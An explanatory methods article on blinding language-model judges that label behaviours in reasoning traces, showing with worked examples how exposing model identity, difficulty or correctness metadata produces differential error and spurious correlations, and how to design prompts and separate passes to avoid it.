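# What a judge model should be told when it labels reasoning: model identity, difficulty and correctness

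## What judge models label and what information comes with a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Traces can run to thousands of words, and a study may include far more than people could read. Researchers who want to know how often models check their work, change course or express doubt therefore tend to have a second language model, the judge, read the traces. The judge gets a trace and a list of defined behaviours, and returns behaviour labels, each marking that a behaviour such as verification is present in the trace or in one sentence of it. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a judge to label 250,976 traces this way, looking for reasoning habits that lead models to stereotyped answers.

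An invented case shows the task. A train leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes; when does it arrive? A model writes:

1. Ninety-five minutes is one hour and 35 minutes.
2. Adding that to 14:40 gives 15:75.
3. Wait, 15:75 is not a time.
4. Seventy-five minutes after 15:00 is 16:15.
5. To check, 14:40 to 15:00 is 20 minutes and 15:00 to 16:15 is 75, which makes 95.
6. The train arrives at 16:15.

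A judge that works sentence by sentence would probably label sentences 3 and 4 as self-correction and sentence 5 as verification. A judge that labels whole traces would report only that both behaviours occur. Whole-trace labels take less compute, but they lose the counts. Under the judge prompt in *Latent Reward Steering* (2026), for instance, a behaviour is present if it appears at least once in the trace. One check and thirty checks therefore get the same label, and a long trace has more chances to get it.

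Researchers then turn the marks into rates. If a model writes 200 traces and the judge finds self-correction in 90 of them, the rate is 45%. Researchers usually also relate the labels to the type of model, the difficulty of the problem or the accuracy of the answer, and any analysis of this kind is a downstream correlation. One example is Behavioral Lift, which is accuracy among traces where the judge marks a behaviour present minus accuracy among traces where it marks the behaviour absent. If 54 of the 90 self-correcting traces end in the right answer (60%) and 88 of the other 110 do (80%), self-correction has a Lift of minus 20 points.

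Real values can be much larger. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, traces labeled "confidence calibration" were right 98.8% of the time and traces without the label 20.0%. The Lift is 72.2 points, less than the plain difference of 78.8, because the study calculates the gap within each question over eight samples and then averages across questions. With a gap that large, a reader would want to know what information the judge had when it assigned the label.

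Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge's task as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material being evaluated, C is its context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over texts, and E is the resulting evaluation. For behaviour labels, x is the trace, and C contains the definitions, the output format and anything else the researcher put in the template.

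Those other things may include metadata, which are facts about a trace that are not part of its text, such as which model wrote it or whether its answer was right. A judge is blind to metadata that the researcher withholds and exposed to metadata that the researcher shows it. Metadata leakage happens when metadata reaches the judge and changes its labels. Metadata can reach the judge openly through C or indirectly through clues in x, such as a style that reveals which model wrote the trace.

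### Labels that rest on wording and labels that need an evaluation

Some behaviours leave a visible sign in the text. The judge in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for a clear, explicit shift in reasoning, and the study's code accepts a positive label only where a cue such as "wait", "hold on" or "actually" appears. The prompt also excludes hedging and stock connectives without an actual correction. The definition of backtracking in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) similarly includes "Wait, that's wrong" but not a simple word of contrast. Anyone with the trace and the definition can label most such cases without knowing whether the final answer was right.

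Other labels require the judge to evaluate the reasoning. To mark logic as sound, a judge has to decide whether each step follows from the last. To mark confidence as calibrated, it has to compare how sure the trace sounds with how likely the answer was to be correct, and the most convenient evidence of that likelihood is whether the answer was correct. A judge with a correctness flag in its prompt could produce a plausible calibration label while hardly reading the trace.

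The label in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* does not simply copy correctness. It appears in 94.7% of sound traces from the image-and-text models and 95.9% from the text-only models, but in only 7.6% and 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is weak. The label could still reflect a general impression of quality, because "lucky guess" and "sound" are themselves assessments of the reasoning.

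Many definitions fall somewhere between. The codebook in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of language models that infer young people's mental health from their online conversations, separates three similar-looking behaviors: expressing unresolved doubt, going back to verify or correct an earlier step, and reassuring oneself without really verifying anything. "I have gone over this and it holds" could be either of the last two, depending on whether the trace shows the checking. In *BIASTRACE*, the label "overthinking" covers "excessive doubt or complexity", including any trace that revisits the same answer options more than three times. A judge can count the revisits, but "excessive" is less precise, and doubt is easier to call excessive when the final answer is wrong than when it is right.

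### Cohen's kappa

Before they trust a judge, researchers usually compare its labels with a person's on a small sample. Raw agreement flatters both parties, because two raters who scattered their labels at random would still agree some of the time. Jacob Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e the share to expect by chance. Suppose a person and a judge label 100 traces for self-correction. Both mark it present in 20 traces and absent in 60, the judge alone finds it in 10, and the person alone in another 10. Then p_o is 0.80. Each rater says "present" 30% of the time, so p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Now take a rarer behaviour, which both find in 2 traces, neither finds in 90, and each alone finds in 4. Raw agreement rises to 92%, yet κ drops to about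 0.29.

Published κ values vary with the label. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two authors read 100 traces and noted whether the model mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it had no solution. Each author's labels agreed with the judge's at a κ of 0.94 and with the other author's at 0.96. Ramineni and colleagues report 0.64 to 0.84 for four of their labels and 0.30 to 0.46 for two more, and they dropped two others that fell below 0.3. Surprisingly, overthinking is in the higher group, while acknowledging possible bias, which one would expect to be plain from the wording, is in the lower. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a label can be applied without evaluating the reasoning.

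Kappa also does not show where the disagreements fall. A judge that misses one self-correction in ten, in right and wrong answers alike, can have the same κ as a judge that misses them mostly in right answers. The second judge's labelling error is differential, meaning that its rate depends on the variable the labels will later be compared with. Only differential error can produce a correlation where none exists.

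### The metadata that travels with a trace

By the time anyone writes the judge's prompt, a good deal of metadata usually sits in the same file as the trace.

| Metadata | Typical form | Why it is at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A model's name, or a tag such as "reasoning" or "baseline" | Researchers file traces by model, often because they mean to compare models |
| Difficulty | A benchmark's level, a contest rating, a success rate across models | It comes with the benchmark, or falls out of the runs themselves |
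| Correctness and reference answer | A right-or-wrong flag; the answer recorded as correct for the item | Scoring tends to come before annotation, and the scorer needs the reference answer |
| Trajectory metrics | Length in tokens; measurements of the model's internal states | Software logs them during generation or soon after |
| Experimental condition | Prompt version, reasoning effort, an intervention on or off | The researchers set it before the model wrote anything |

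Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, had nearly all of this information. They ran six reasoning-trained models and their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, scored the answers, and estimated each problem's difficulty from the successes and failures of 32 models. They also recorded hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token, and measured how direct their path was by dividing the straight-line distance from the first state to the last by the length of the whole path. They then had language-model judges label the traces sentence by sentence, and compared the labels with the path measurements.

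These fields carry information about one another. A difficulty estimate based on success rates gives a judge some indication of whether an answer is likely to be right. Directness falls mechanically as a trace gets longer, and harder problems draw longer traces, so a judge can infer something about both length and difficulty from a directness value. Difficulty also depends on how it is measured. Gjølbye and colleagues' estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the five levels printed in the MATH benchmark, and of 0.55 with the ratings of the programming problems.

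Adding any of these fields to a judge's prompt takes one more placeholder in the template, and published prompts differ in what they include. The user prompt in *CEDAR-GRPO* opens with the dataset's name, which reveals the subject and rough level if the benchmark is well known. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge gets the problem, the trace and the model's final answer. A separate program checks the solutions, and the researchers combine its results with the labels only after the judge has finished. *Latent Reward Steering* gives the judge only the problem and the trace, and tells it not to assess the final answer except where the trace itself verifies a result.

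A judge can sometimes infer information that the template leaves out. In the train example, sentence 6 states the answer, and any current model can do the sum to check it. A trace can also reveal the experimental condition. Ramineni and colleagues ran every model under two prompts, one of which told the model to stay aware of possible bias, and a trace written under that prompt may well repeat the prompt's words.

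### What blinding does for human raters

Medical researchers have worried about informed raters for much longer. Blinding an outcome assessor means not telling the person who scores a patient's progress which treatment the patient had. The best evidence of bias comes from trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors scored the same outcome. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure in the treated group relative to the control group, once from each set of assessors, and divided the non-blinded ratio by the blinded one. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that non-blinded assessors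 exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured by the odds ratio, by 36% on average. Results for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in some trials the non-blinded assessors judged the treatment less favourably than the blinded ones did.

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. The bias came from how the disagreements were distributed. Non-blinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated groups (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the control groups (563 against 686). They were lenient in both groups, but more so in the treated groups, where they had reason to expect success. This is differential error, and a judge model with the same pattern of errors could easily pass an agreement check.

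A later and larger study found no such effect. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) drew on 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios between trials without and with blinded assessors was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). They acknowledge that blinding may matter less than most researchers believe. But they compared different trials, which differ in much besides blinding, and they name confounding and imprecision as other possible explanations. They still advise keeping blinding as a safeguard.

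The systematic review *The impact of blinding on trial results* also looked at comparisons both within and between trials. It rates the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as moderate certainty for within-trial comparisons and low certainty for between-trial comparisons. The within-trial evidence deserves more weight here because those comparisons hold the patients fixed and vary what the assessor knows. Researchers can do the same with traces by judging each one with and without its metadata, which is called a redaction check.

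In studies of diagnostic tests, the same problem is called review bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* defines it as the error that arises when knowing the result of one test influences how another is interpreted and brings the two into agreement. In one of the three studies, police officers had to identify the type of drug a subject had taken from the subject's appearance and behaviour. They knew beforehand that the subjects would have taken drugs, and from which categories, so they could rule out everything else, which inflated their measured accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that the bias can be larger when a test depends on subjective assessment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a pooled ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately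 subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Perhaps the closest parallel is in personnel psychology. To check whether its hiring test predicts performance, a firm asks supervisors to rate the people it hired. If the supervisors have already seen the test scores, some of them will rate the high scorers generously, and the test will seem to predict performance even if it doesn't. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. A judge model is in the same position as these supervisors if it knows which answers were right and its labels are then used to calculate Behavioral Lift.

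Knowing an outcome also affects the judgment of people with no stake in it. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of a historical episode, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, along with four possible outcomes. He told some participants nothing about the ending and told the others that one of the four had happened, varying which one between groups. Participants who were told an ending judged it to have been more likely beforehand than those who weren't, and they gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it. This hindsight bias persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

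Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions. Participants rated choices such as a surgeon's decision to operate at stated odds, in versions where the patient lived or died. They rated the decision higher when it ended well, even though they felt that the outcome should not count. A judge model that sees a correctness flag while grading the logic of a trace has almost the same task. If it shows the same bias, telling it in the prompt to disregard the flag will not be enough.

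## How information given to the judge distorts later correlations

A judge's error rates in each group of traces determine how far its labels distort a comparison between the groups. Take one such group, say all the traces that reached the right answer. Let p be the behaviour's prevalence, the share of traces that truly contain it. Let s be the judge's hit rate, the share of those traces that it labels, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of the other traces that it labels anyway. The labelled share q is then

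q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A blind judge with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 gets even this simple rate slightly wrong. If 40% of the traces contain self-correction, it labels 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 38%, as containing it. If only 10% do, it labels 17%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate p equals f / (1 − s + f), a formula that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives for language models that label online content. For this judge that rate is 33%, so it overstates how often any rarer behaviour occurs and understates how often any more common one does.

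### Equal and unequal error rates

Comparisons between groups are more forgiving, provided that s and f are the same in both. This is non-differential error. Write 1 for right traces and 0 for wrong ones, subtract one labelled share from the other, and most of the error cancels:

q₁ − q₀ = (s − f)(p₁ − p₀)

The blind judge shrinks every true gap between right and wrong traces to 70% of its size. If self-correction occurs in 50% of right traces and 30% of wrong ones, the judge labels it in 45% and 31%. With 60% of answers right, Behavioral Lift drops from about 20 points to 14. If there is no true gap, any gap in the judge's labels is due to chance.

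With differential error, s or f depends on the group, so the cancellation fails. Guidance for epidemiologists makes the same distinction. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* states that non-differential error in an exposure pulls the estimated effect towards zero, with some exceptions. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing bias in studies of workplace hazards, adds that differential error can push an estimate in either direction.

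In a hypothetical set of 1,000 traces, 600 are right, and self-correction appears in 40% of both the right and the wrong traces, so it has no relation to accuracy. The exposed judge, which is given a correctness flag, has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 on right traces, compared with 0.7 and 0.05 on wrong traces.

| | Right traces (600) | Wrong traces (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly contain self-correction | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
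| Blind judge labels | 228 (38%) | 152 (38%) |
| Exposed judge, hits | 216 of 240 | 112 of 160 |
| Exposed judge, false alarms | 72 of 360 | 12 of 240 |
| Exposed judge labels | 288 (48%) | 124 (31%) |

The exposed judge labels 412 traces, of which 288 are right (69.9%). Of the 588 it leaves unlabelled, 312 are right (53.1%). This gives a Behavioral Lift of about 17 points, although there is no real relationship between the label and correctness. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports a 72.2-point Lift for confidence calibration, which is also a simple difference over pooled traces (98.8% against 26.7% for the image-and-text models; 20.0% is the text-only figure). The judge in that paper saw the reference answer.

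The rates might move this way because a judge told that an answer was right accepts a vague sentence such as "let me make sure" as evidence of the behaviour, which raises hits and false alarms together. A judge told that the answer was wrong may require clearer evidence. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models that label documents about named people and organisations. The models followed explicit cues, but where the text offered no evidence, they based the label on memorised information. If flags work like names, they should affect labels most in traces whose wording doesn't settle whether the behaviour occurred.

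When the error rates differ, the gap in labelled shares has three parts:

q₁ − q₀ = (s₀ − f₀)(p₁ − p₀) + (s₁ − s₀)·p₁ + (f₁ − f₀)·(1 − p₁)

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage, and the other two come from the exposure. In the example, the three terms are 0, 0.08 and 0.09. False alarms contribute slightly more than hits because most traces lack the behaviour, even though the false-alarm rate moved by 15 points and the hit rate by 20. For a rare behaviour, false alarms would account for nearly all of the distortion.

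The exposure terms can also outweigh a real difference. If the exposed judge is unchanged but self-correction occurs in 40% of right traces and 50% of wrong ones, the true Lift is about minus 10 points. The judge labels self-correction in 48% of right traces and 37.5% of wrong ones, so the measured Lift is about plus 10 points.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives an equivalent expression for a judge that compares two versions of a product. In a numerical illustration, 63% of the old version's outputs are good, compared with 65% of the new version's. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good outputs and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones. If the judge recognises 87% of the new version's good outputs and still passes 5% of the bad ones, its scores show a decline of 0.25 points instead of the true 2-point improvement.

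An agreement check would do little to reveal these distortions. In the self-correction example, the blind judge labels 86% of traces correctly (κ = 0.71) and the exposed judge labels 84% correctly (κ = 0.68), and most researchers would accept either judge.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling error can bias later results even when accuracy is above 90%. For example, suppose a rare behaviour occurs in 5% of both right and wrong traces. A judge catches 90% of cases in both groups, but its false-alarm rate is 6% on right traces and 2% on wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, the judge labels 95% of traces correctly but still produces a Lift of more than 11 points, although the true Lift is zero.

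### Scores and continuous metadata

Some labels are scores, such as a rating of how tentative a trace sounds, and some metadata, such as difficulty, is continuous. Let L be the judge's score, B the score that the trace deserves, and Z the metadata that the judge sees. If the judge adds γ for each unit of Z, then

L = B + γZ + ε

where ε is noise unrelated to B or Z. Taking the covariance of both sides with Z gives

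Cov(L, Z) = Cov(B, Z) + γ·Var(Z)

The last term is present whether or not B is correlated with Z. Suppose B and Z are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, γ is 0.3, and the noise has a variance of 0.2. The covariance of L with Z is then 0.3, and the variance of L is 1 + 0.09 + 0.2 = 1.29, so the correlation between L and Z is 0.3/√1.29, or about 0.26.

The distortion can also affect a variable that the judge never saw. Say Z is difficulty, and trace length correlates 0.4 with difficulty but not at all with B. The covariance of L with length is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the correlation is about 0.11. In a sample of 1,000 traces that would be highly significant, and a researcher who checked the prompt for mentions of length would find none.

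Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan give the general result in *Large Language Models* (2024). When researchers regress a label on other variables, each coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from regressing the labelling error on the same variables. In the example above, that extra coefficient is γ. When researchers instead use the label as a predictor, for example using a behaviour label to predict accuracy, the estimate is the true coefficient, rescaled, plus a bias from any correlation between the labels and whatever else affects the outcome.

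A judge's errors can distort a comparison between groups even when they average zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a language model that scores one of two equal-sized groups δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low. The estimated difference between the groups is then off by δ.

The size of γ for a real judge has to be measured, but language models do respond to information of this kind. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues about prestige shifted annotations by 12 to 13 points, and argues that this shift is far too large and systematic to treat as random noise.

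### Which analyses suffer

Revealing model identity to the judge distorts comparisons between models. Suppose the judge sees one model's traces tagged "reasoning" and the other's tagged "baseline", and its error rates differ between the two models as they did between right and wrong answers. If both models actually correct themselves in 40% of traces, the labels would show 48% for the reasoning model and 31% for the baseline. A researcher would then report that reasoning training had raised self-correction by about half.

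Telling the judge how difficult a problem is can distort trends across difficulty levels. If self-correction stays at 40% across five levels, but the judge's hit rate rises in equal steps from 0.7 to 0.9 and its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.2, the share labelled as self-correction rises from 31% at the easiest level to 48% at the hardest. This also distorts any comparison with accuracy, because harder problems get more wrong answers. If the levels are equally common and accuracy falls in equal steps from 90% to 30%, the pooled Lift is minus 5 points, even though it is zero within each level. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure might conclude that self-correction is associated with wrong answers, although the judge never saw whether an answer was right.

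Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect runs through another. A researcher might use it to ask whether hard problems lower scores partly because models check their work less on them. The usual estimate multiplies two coefficients, path a from difficulty to the behaviour and path b from the behaviour to the score with difficulty held constant. Information given to the judge can distort both. If the judge sees difficulty, γ enters path a directly. If it sees the score, its labels partly reflect the score, which creates a spurious path b. Because scores fall as difficulty rises, this also distorts path a.

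A worked example shows roughly how large the distortion can be. Difficulty and a partial-credit score each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The behaviour also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to both. The judge sees both fields, lowers its rating by 0.3 for each unit of difficulty and raises it by 0.3 for each unit of score, with a noise variance of 0.2 as before.

- Path a comes out at −0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.45.
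- Path b comes out at (0.3 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.09 × 0.75 + 0.2), or about 0.18, where 0.75 is the variance of the score that difficulty does not explain.
- Their product is −0.08, which is 16% of the total effect of difficulty.

The researcher would conclude that about a sixth of the effect of difficulty runs through checking. By contrast, random noise in a blind judge's scores tends to weaken path b, so the analysis understates real mediation and attributes the rest to the direct effect.

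### Differential error from a blind judge

Withholding a field from the judge removes one source of differential error, but the judge's errors can still correlate with that field. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings were for remote work, and then related the marks to pay. The model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Although it never saw the salary field, the postings it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. This is probably because of length. The model caught postings that announced remote work near the top and missed those that mentioned it once in a long description, and longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs.

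As a result, the estimated pay gap for remote work was 0.086 on a log scale, against about 0.14 after correction. To separate the effect of the number of misses from that of their pattern, Farahat kept the number of misses in each group of similar postings the same but chose at random which postings were missed, and about two thirds of the bias disappeared. Checking the postings that the model had marked would not have revealed the problem, since about 95% of those marks agreed with the text.

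Reasoning traces have the same weakness. A judge that overlooks a single self-correction in the middle of 8,000 words will miss more self-corrections in long traces, and long traces are more common with hard problems and wrong answers. Withholding metadata would not fix this, and a redaction check would not detect it, because the judge overlooks the sentence with or without the metadata.

Error rates can also differ by model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used s − f, the factor by which a judge shrinks a true gap, to measure how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a value of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the judge's raw verdicts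 showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. These judges were grading correctness, not labelling behaviours, so the numbers may not apply to behaviour labels. But a researcher who compares behaviour rates between models assumes that s and f are equal for both, and Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that.

### More traces and more judges

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. In the self-correction example, the exposed judge's false gap of 17 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 36 with 100 traces, 11 to 23 with 1,000, and 16.2 to 17.4 with 100,000. A researcher with 100 traces would probably report no clear effect, which is correct, while one with 100,000 would report a precise estimate of an effect that does not exist. Farahat drew 200 samples of 35,618 from the LinkedIn postings, with replacement, and none of the 200 confidence intervals contained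 the true coefficient.

Adding judges doesn't remove the bias if they all see the same metadata. Averaging the scores of ten judges with the same γ and independent noise cuts the noise variance from 0.2 to 0.02 but leaves the bias γZ unchanged, so the false correlation with Z rises from 0.26 to 0.28.

If three exposed judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote on yes-or-no labels would cut the false gap from 17 points to 13, and more judges would cut it further. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a flag that sways one judge on a borderline trace will probably sway the others too. A vote doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

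Language models share errors even without a common flag. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Replacing the judge may change the bias without removing it, so *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) treats choosing a labelling model as implicitly choosing an error profile.

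### When exposure does no harm

Exposure is harmless if the judge ignores what it sees, so that γ is zero. In a small direct test by Farahat, a human reader classified 200 postings for remote work with the salary visible, and later classified them again without it. The classifications tracked pay more steeply in the first reading, with a slope of 0.14 against 0.05 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.01 to 0.18). Since the blind reading came second, practice may explain part of the change. A language model that read the same postings both ways showed no such effect, with slopes of 0.06 and 0.07. This is evidence against assuming that exposure biases every judge. But remote work is fairly concrete, and a judge deciding whether doubt is "excessive" has more room to be swayed.

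Exposure also does little harm when the judge uses metadata that is unrelated to everything in the analysis, such as a randomly assigned batch number. If the batch number swayed the judge, γZ would act as extra noise. With the values used above, a variable that truly correlates 0.40 with the behaviour would correlate 0.37 with a blind judge's scores and 0.35 with an exposed judge's. A field with the same value for every trace also does little harm. It may change the overall rate, but it gives the judge no basis for treating groups differently.

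Study design can prevent a field shown to the judge from biasing a comparison. If two models answer exactly the same problems, difficulty has the same distribution in both sets of traces. Showing the judge the difficulty then cannot create a difference between the models, provided the judge reacts to it in the same way for both. The labels would still be unsafe for measuring a trend over difficulty or a correlation with trace length, which matters if the researchers publish them and others run those analyses.

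## Deciding which fields the judge receives

What a judge should see depends on what the researcher will do with its labels, so the decision starts with the analysis plan. The order of work is:

1. Write down every downstream analysis, including those that other people are likely to run if the labels become public.
2. List every field that could reach the prompt, openly or by accident.
3. Withhold each field that an analysis will compare with the labels, unless the definition of a behaviour needs it.
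4. Label the behaviours that need such a field in a separate, later pass.
5. Save the exact prompts, with every slot filled in, along with the judge's replies.

The third step depends on deciding what is needed. One way to test this is to give a colleague the definition and a few traces and see what else they ask for. In the train example, anyone can tell from the trace alone that sentence 5 is verification. If the definition were "a check that catches a real error", the colleague would also have to know whether there was an error.

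A definition like that can often be split. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* is about three things: whether the answer was right, whether the model changed its reasoning partway, and whether the change helped. Only the second needs a judge, and the judge doesn't need to know how any trace ended. A program can score the answers by matching them against the reference answers, as the study did, and comparing accuracy with and without a change then shows whether the change helped.

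### Separate passes

Some behaviours can't be split this way. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied models that are supposed to translate a puzzle into a program and leave the solving to the program. They wanted to know how often a model solves the puzzle in its trace anyway, and whether the program then simply takes over that answer. Nobody can answer the second question without seeing the program. They therefore ran the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, in three passes:

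- In the first, the judge sees the problem and one segment of the trace, and labels each paragraph as solving or not.
- In the second, it sees only the paragraphs labelled as solving, plus the program's output, and writes out the answer that the trace reached, if there is one.
- In the third, it sees the problem, the trace, the program and the output, and decides how much the program took from the trace.

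Scripts then check whether the trace's answer matches the output and whether it is correct. The judge was not one of the models under study.

The first pass runs without the program, so the program can't affect the labels on the trace. Separating the passes also provides a consistency check. A program can't take its answer from a trace that contains no solving, but independent passes could still produce that combination of labels. This happened for only 6 of the 163 programs that the judge marked as taking something from the trace. If one prompt had asked both questions, the judge would probably have kept its answers consistent, and a low count would have meant little.

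The second pass is less well protected against bias because the judge sees the program's output while extracting the trace's answer. A script then compares the answer with the output, and they match in 88% of the cases that allow a comparison. Under the third step of the procedure, the judge should not see the output in this pass, because it could read an unclear passage as whatever the program printed. The judge agreed with reference labels on whether the trace reached a complete answer for 39 of 40 traces, so gross errors look rare. Running the pass again without the output would test more directly whether the output influences the judge.

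Amonkar and colleagues also report two kinds of human check separately. A person who labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it on 103. A person who could see the judge's evidence agreed with 38 of 40 labels on programs. The second figure is weaker evidence, since the judge's argument may have persuaded the checker.

Each call to a judge normally starts afresh, so the order of the passes doesn't affect the labels unless the output of one pass is given to the next. Researchers should still finalize the blind labels before they look at the exposed ones, or they may be tempted to adjust a definition until the two sets agree.

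### Accidental routes

Information can still reach the judge after a researcher deletes its slot from the template. File names are an obvious route, because researchers tend to name files by model or training step. The output files in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* have the training step in their names, and one of the study's questions is whether changes of reasoning become more common with training. Its template has no slot for the file name, but a researcher who pastes whole records into a prompt would include it.

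An item's identifier can also hint at its difficulty. Codeforces, a programming contest site, letters the problems in each round roughly from easy to hard, so an identifier ending in G suggests a difficult problem. A random identifier still distinguishes the item from others without giving the judge this hint.

The problem text may also contain metadata. One task in *The Illusion of Insight* is a sliding-block puzzle, and the model's instructions list the board, its size and the minimum number of moves, which the study also uses to grade difficulty. If the problem slot in the judge's template holds the same text the model received, the judge receives the difficulty too.

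Splitting a long trace into numbered segments can also hint at the problem's difficulty. Amonkar and colleagues cut traces into segments of at most 2,000 tokens because the judge often got stuck in loops on longer ones. In a pilot with an earlier prompt, 83% of responses to 6,000-token segments looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 7% at 2,000. Each request gives the segment's number and the total, and the longest trace had 58 segments. A judge that reads "segment 40 of 58" can infer that the trace is long and that the problem was probably hard. It would have been enough to tell the judge that the text was an excerpt.

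Sorting batches by model is a problem when one request contains several traces, because traces by the same model share a style and the judge may settle on one standard for the whole batch. Sending one trace per request avoids this. Shuffling the order across models is still worthwhile, because the judge may change during a long run. The model DeepSeek served under one name changed while Amonkar and colleagues were generating traces, and when they repeated 20 earlier prompts, the new traces were four to five times shorter. If a judge changed like that between labelling one model's traces and another's, the change would look like a difference between the two models.

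A question about correctness in the same output form is easy to overlook because the judge, not the researcher, supplies the information. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so if the question about correctness comes before the one about self-correction, the second label depends partly on the first. The main text of *The Illusion of Insight* describes a single rubric that covers correctness, the change of reasoning and whether the change helped, but the prompt printed in its appendix covers only the change. These are different annotations, and readers can tell them apart only because the paper includes the prompt.

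The same prompt also includes a list of cue words that a program found in the trace, and the position of the first one. The cues come from the trace, so they add no outside information, but they suggest to the judge where to look and what to find.

Sometimes the judge needs information that reveals the experimental condition. In one experiment, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders, which cut solving by 97%. The judge needed the altered problem and a note that choosing among placeholders counts as solving, and both revealed the condition. A person reviewed ten paragraphs that the judge had marked as solving in this condition and accepted only four. The judge was overcounting, which made the reduction look smaller than it was. Undercounting would have exaggerated the reduction, and only the human review could show which error the judge was making.

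The safest way to build a prompt is to list the fields to include, rather than remove fields from a full record. Reading a few dozen finished prompts from each group side by side will catch most of the unwanted information that remains, but only a test on the labels can show whether the judge uses it.

### Gjølbye and colleagues' sentence labels

Gjølbye and colleagues were more careful than most about what their judges saw. They wanted to know whether difficulty changes the path of a model's hidden states beyond making it longer, so they regressed the path's directness on the logarithm of trace length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On programming problems, the median correlation for the six reasoning models was −0.73 before this correction and +0.41 after it, meaning that harder problems tended to have straighter paths than their length predicted.

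To find out which behaviours accompany this pattern, they had three small judges label the traces: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. Every sentence gets exactly one label from each of them, and a majority vote decides. There are six behaviours:

- strategy shifting, where the model abandons or replaces its approach
- uncertainty monitoring, where it expresses doubt without yet changing course, as in "Wait, let me check..."
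- self-correction, where it finds and fixes a specific error
- verification, where it checks a result
- problem restatement
- subgoal decomposition, where it breaks the problem into named parts

The judges' sentence labels agree at a κ of 0.72. Their rates per problem correlate at 0.85 on average, partly because scattered disagreements about single sentences cancel out over a trace.

The prompt contains the definitions and the solution segment, divided into sentences. For reasoning models, this segment is the text between their thinking markers. For the instruction-tuned baselines, it stops at the first code block, so the judge doesn't normally see the finished program. If the software finds no such boundary, it uses the whole output, including the answer. The researchers withheld model identity, difficulty, correctness, the trajectory metrics and the labels showing which models form a pair.

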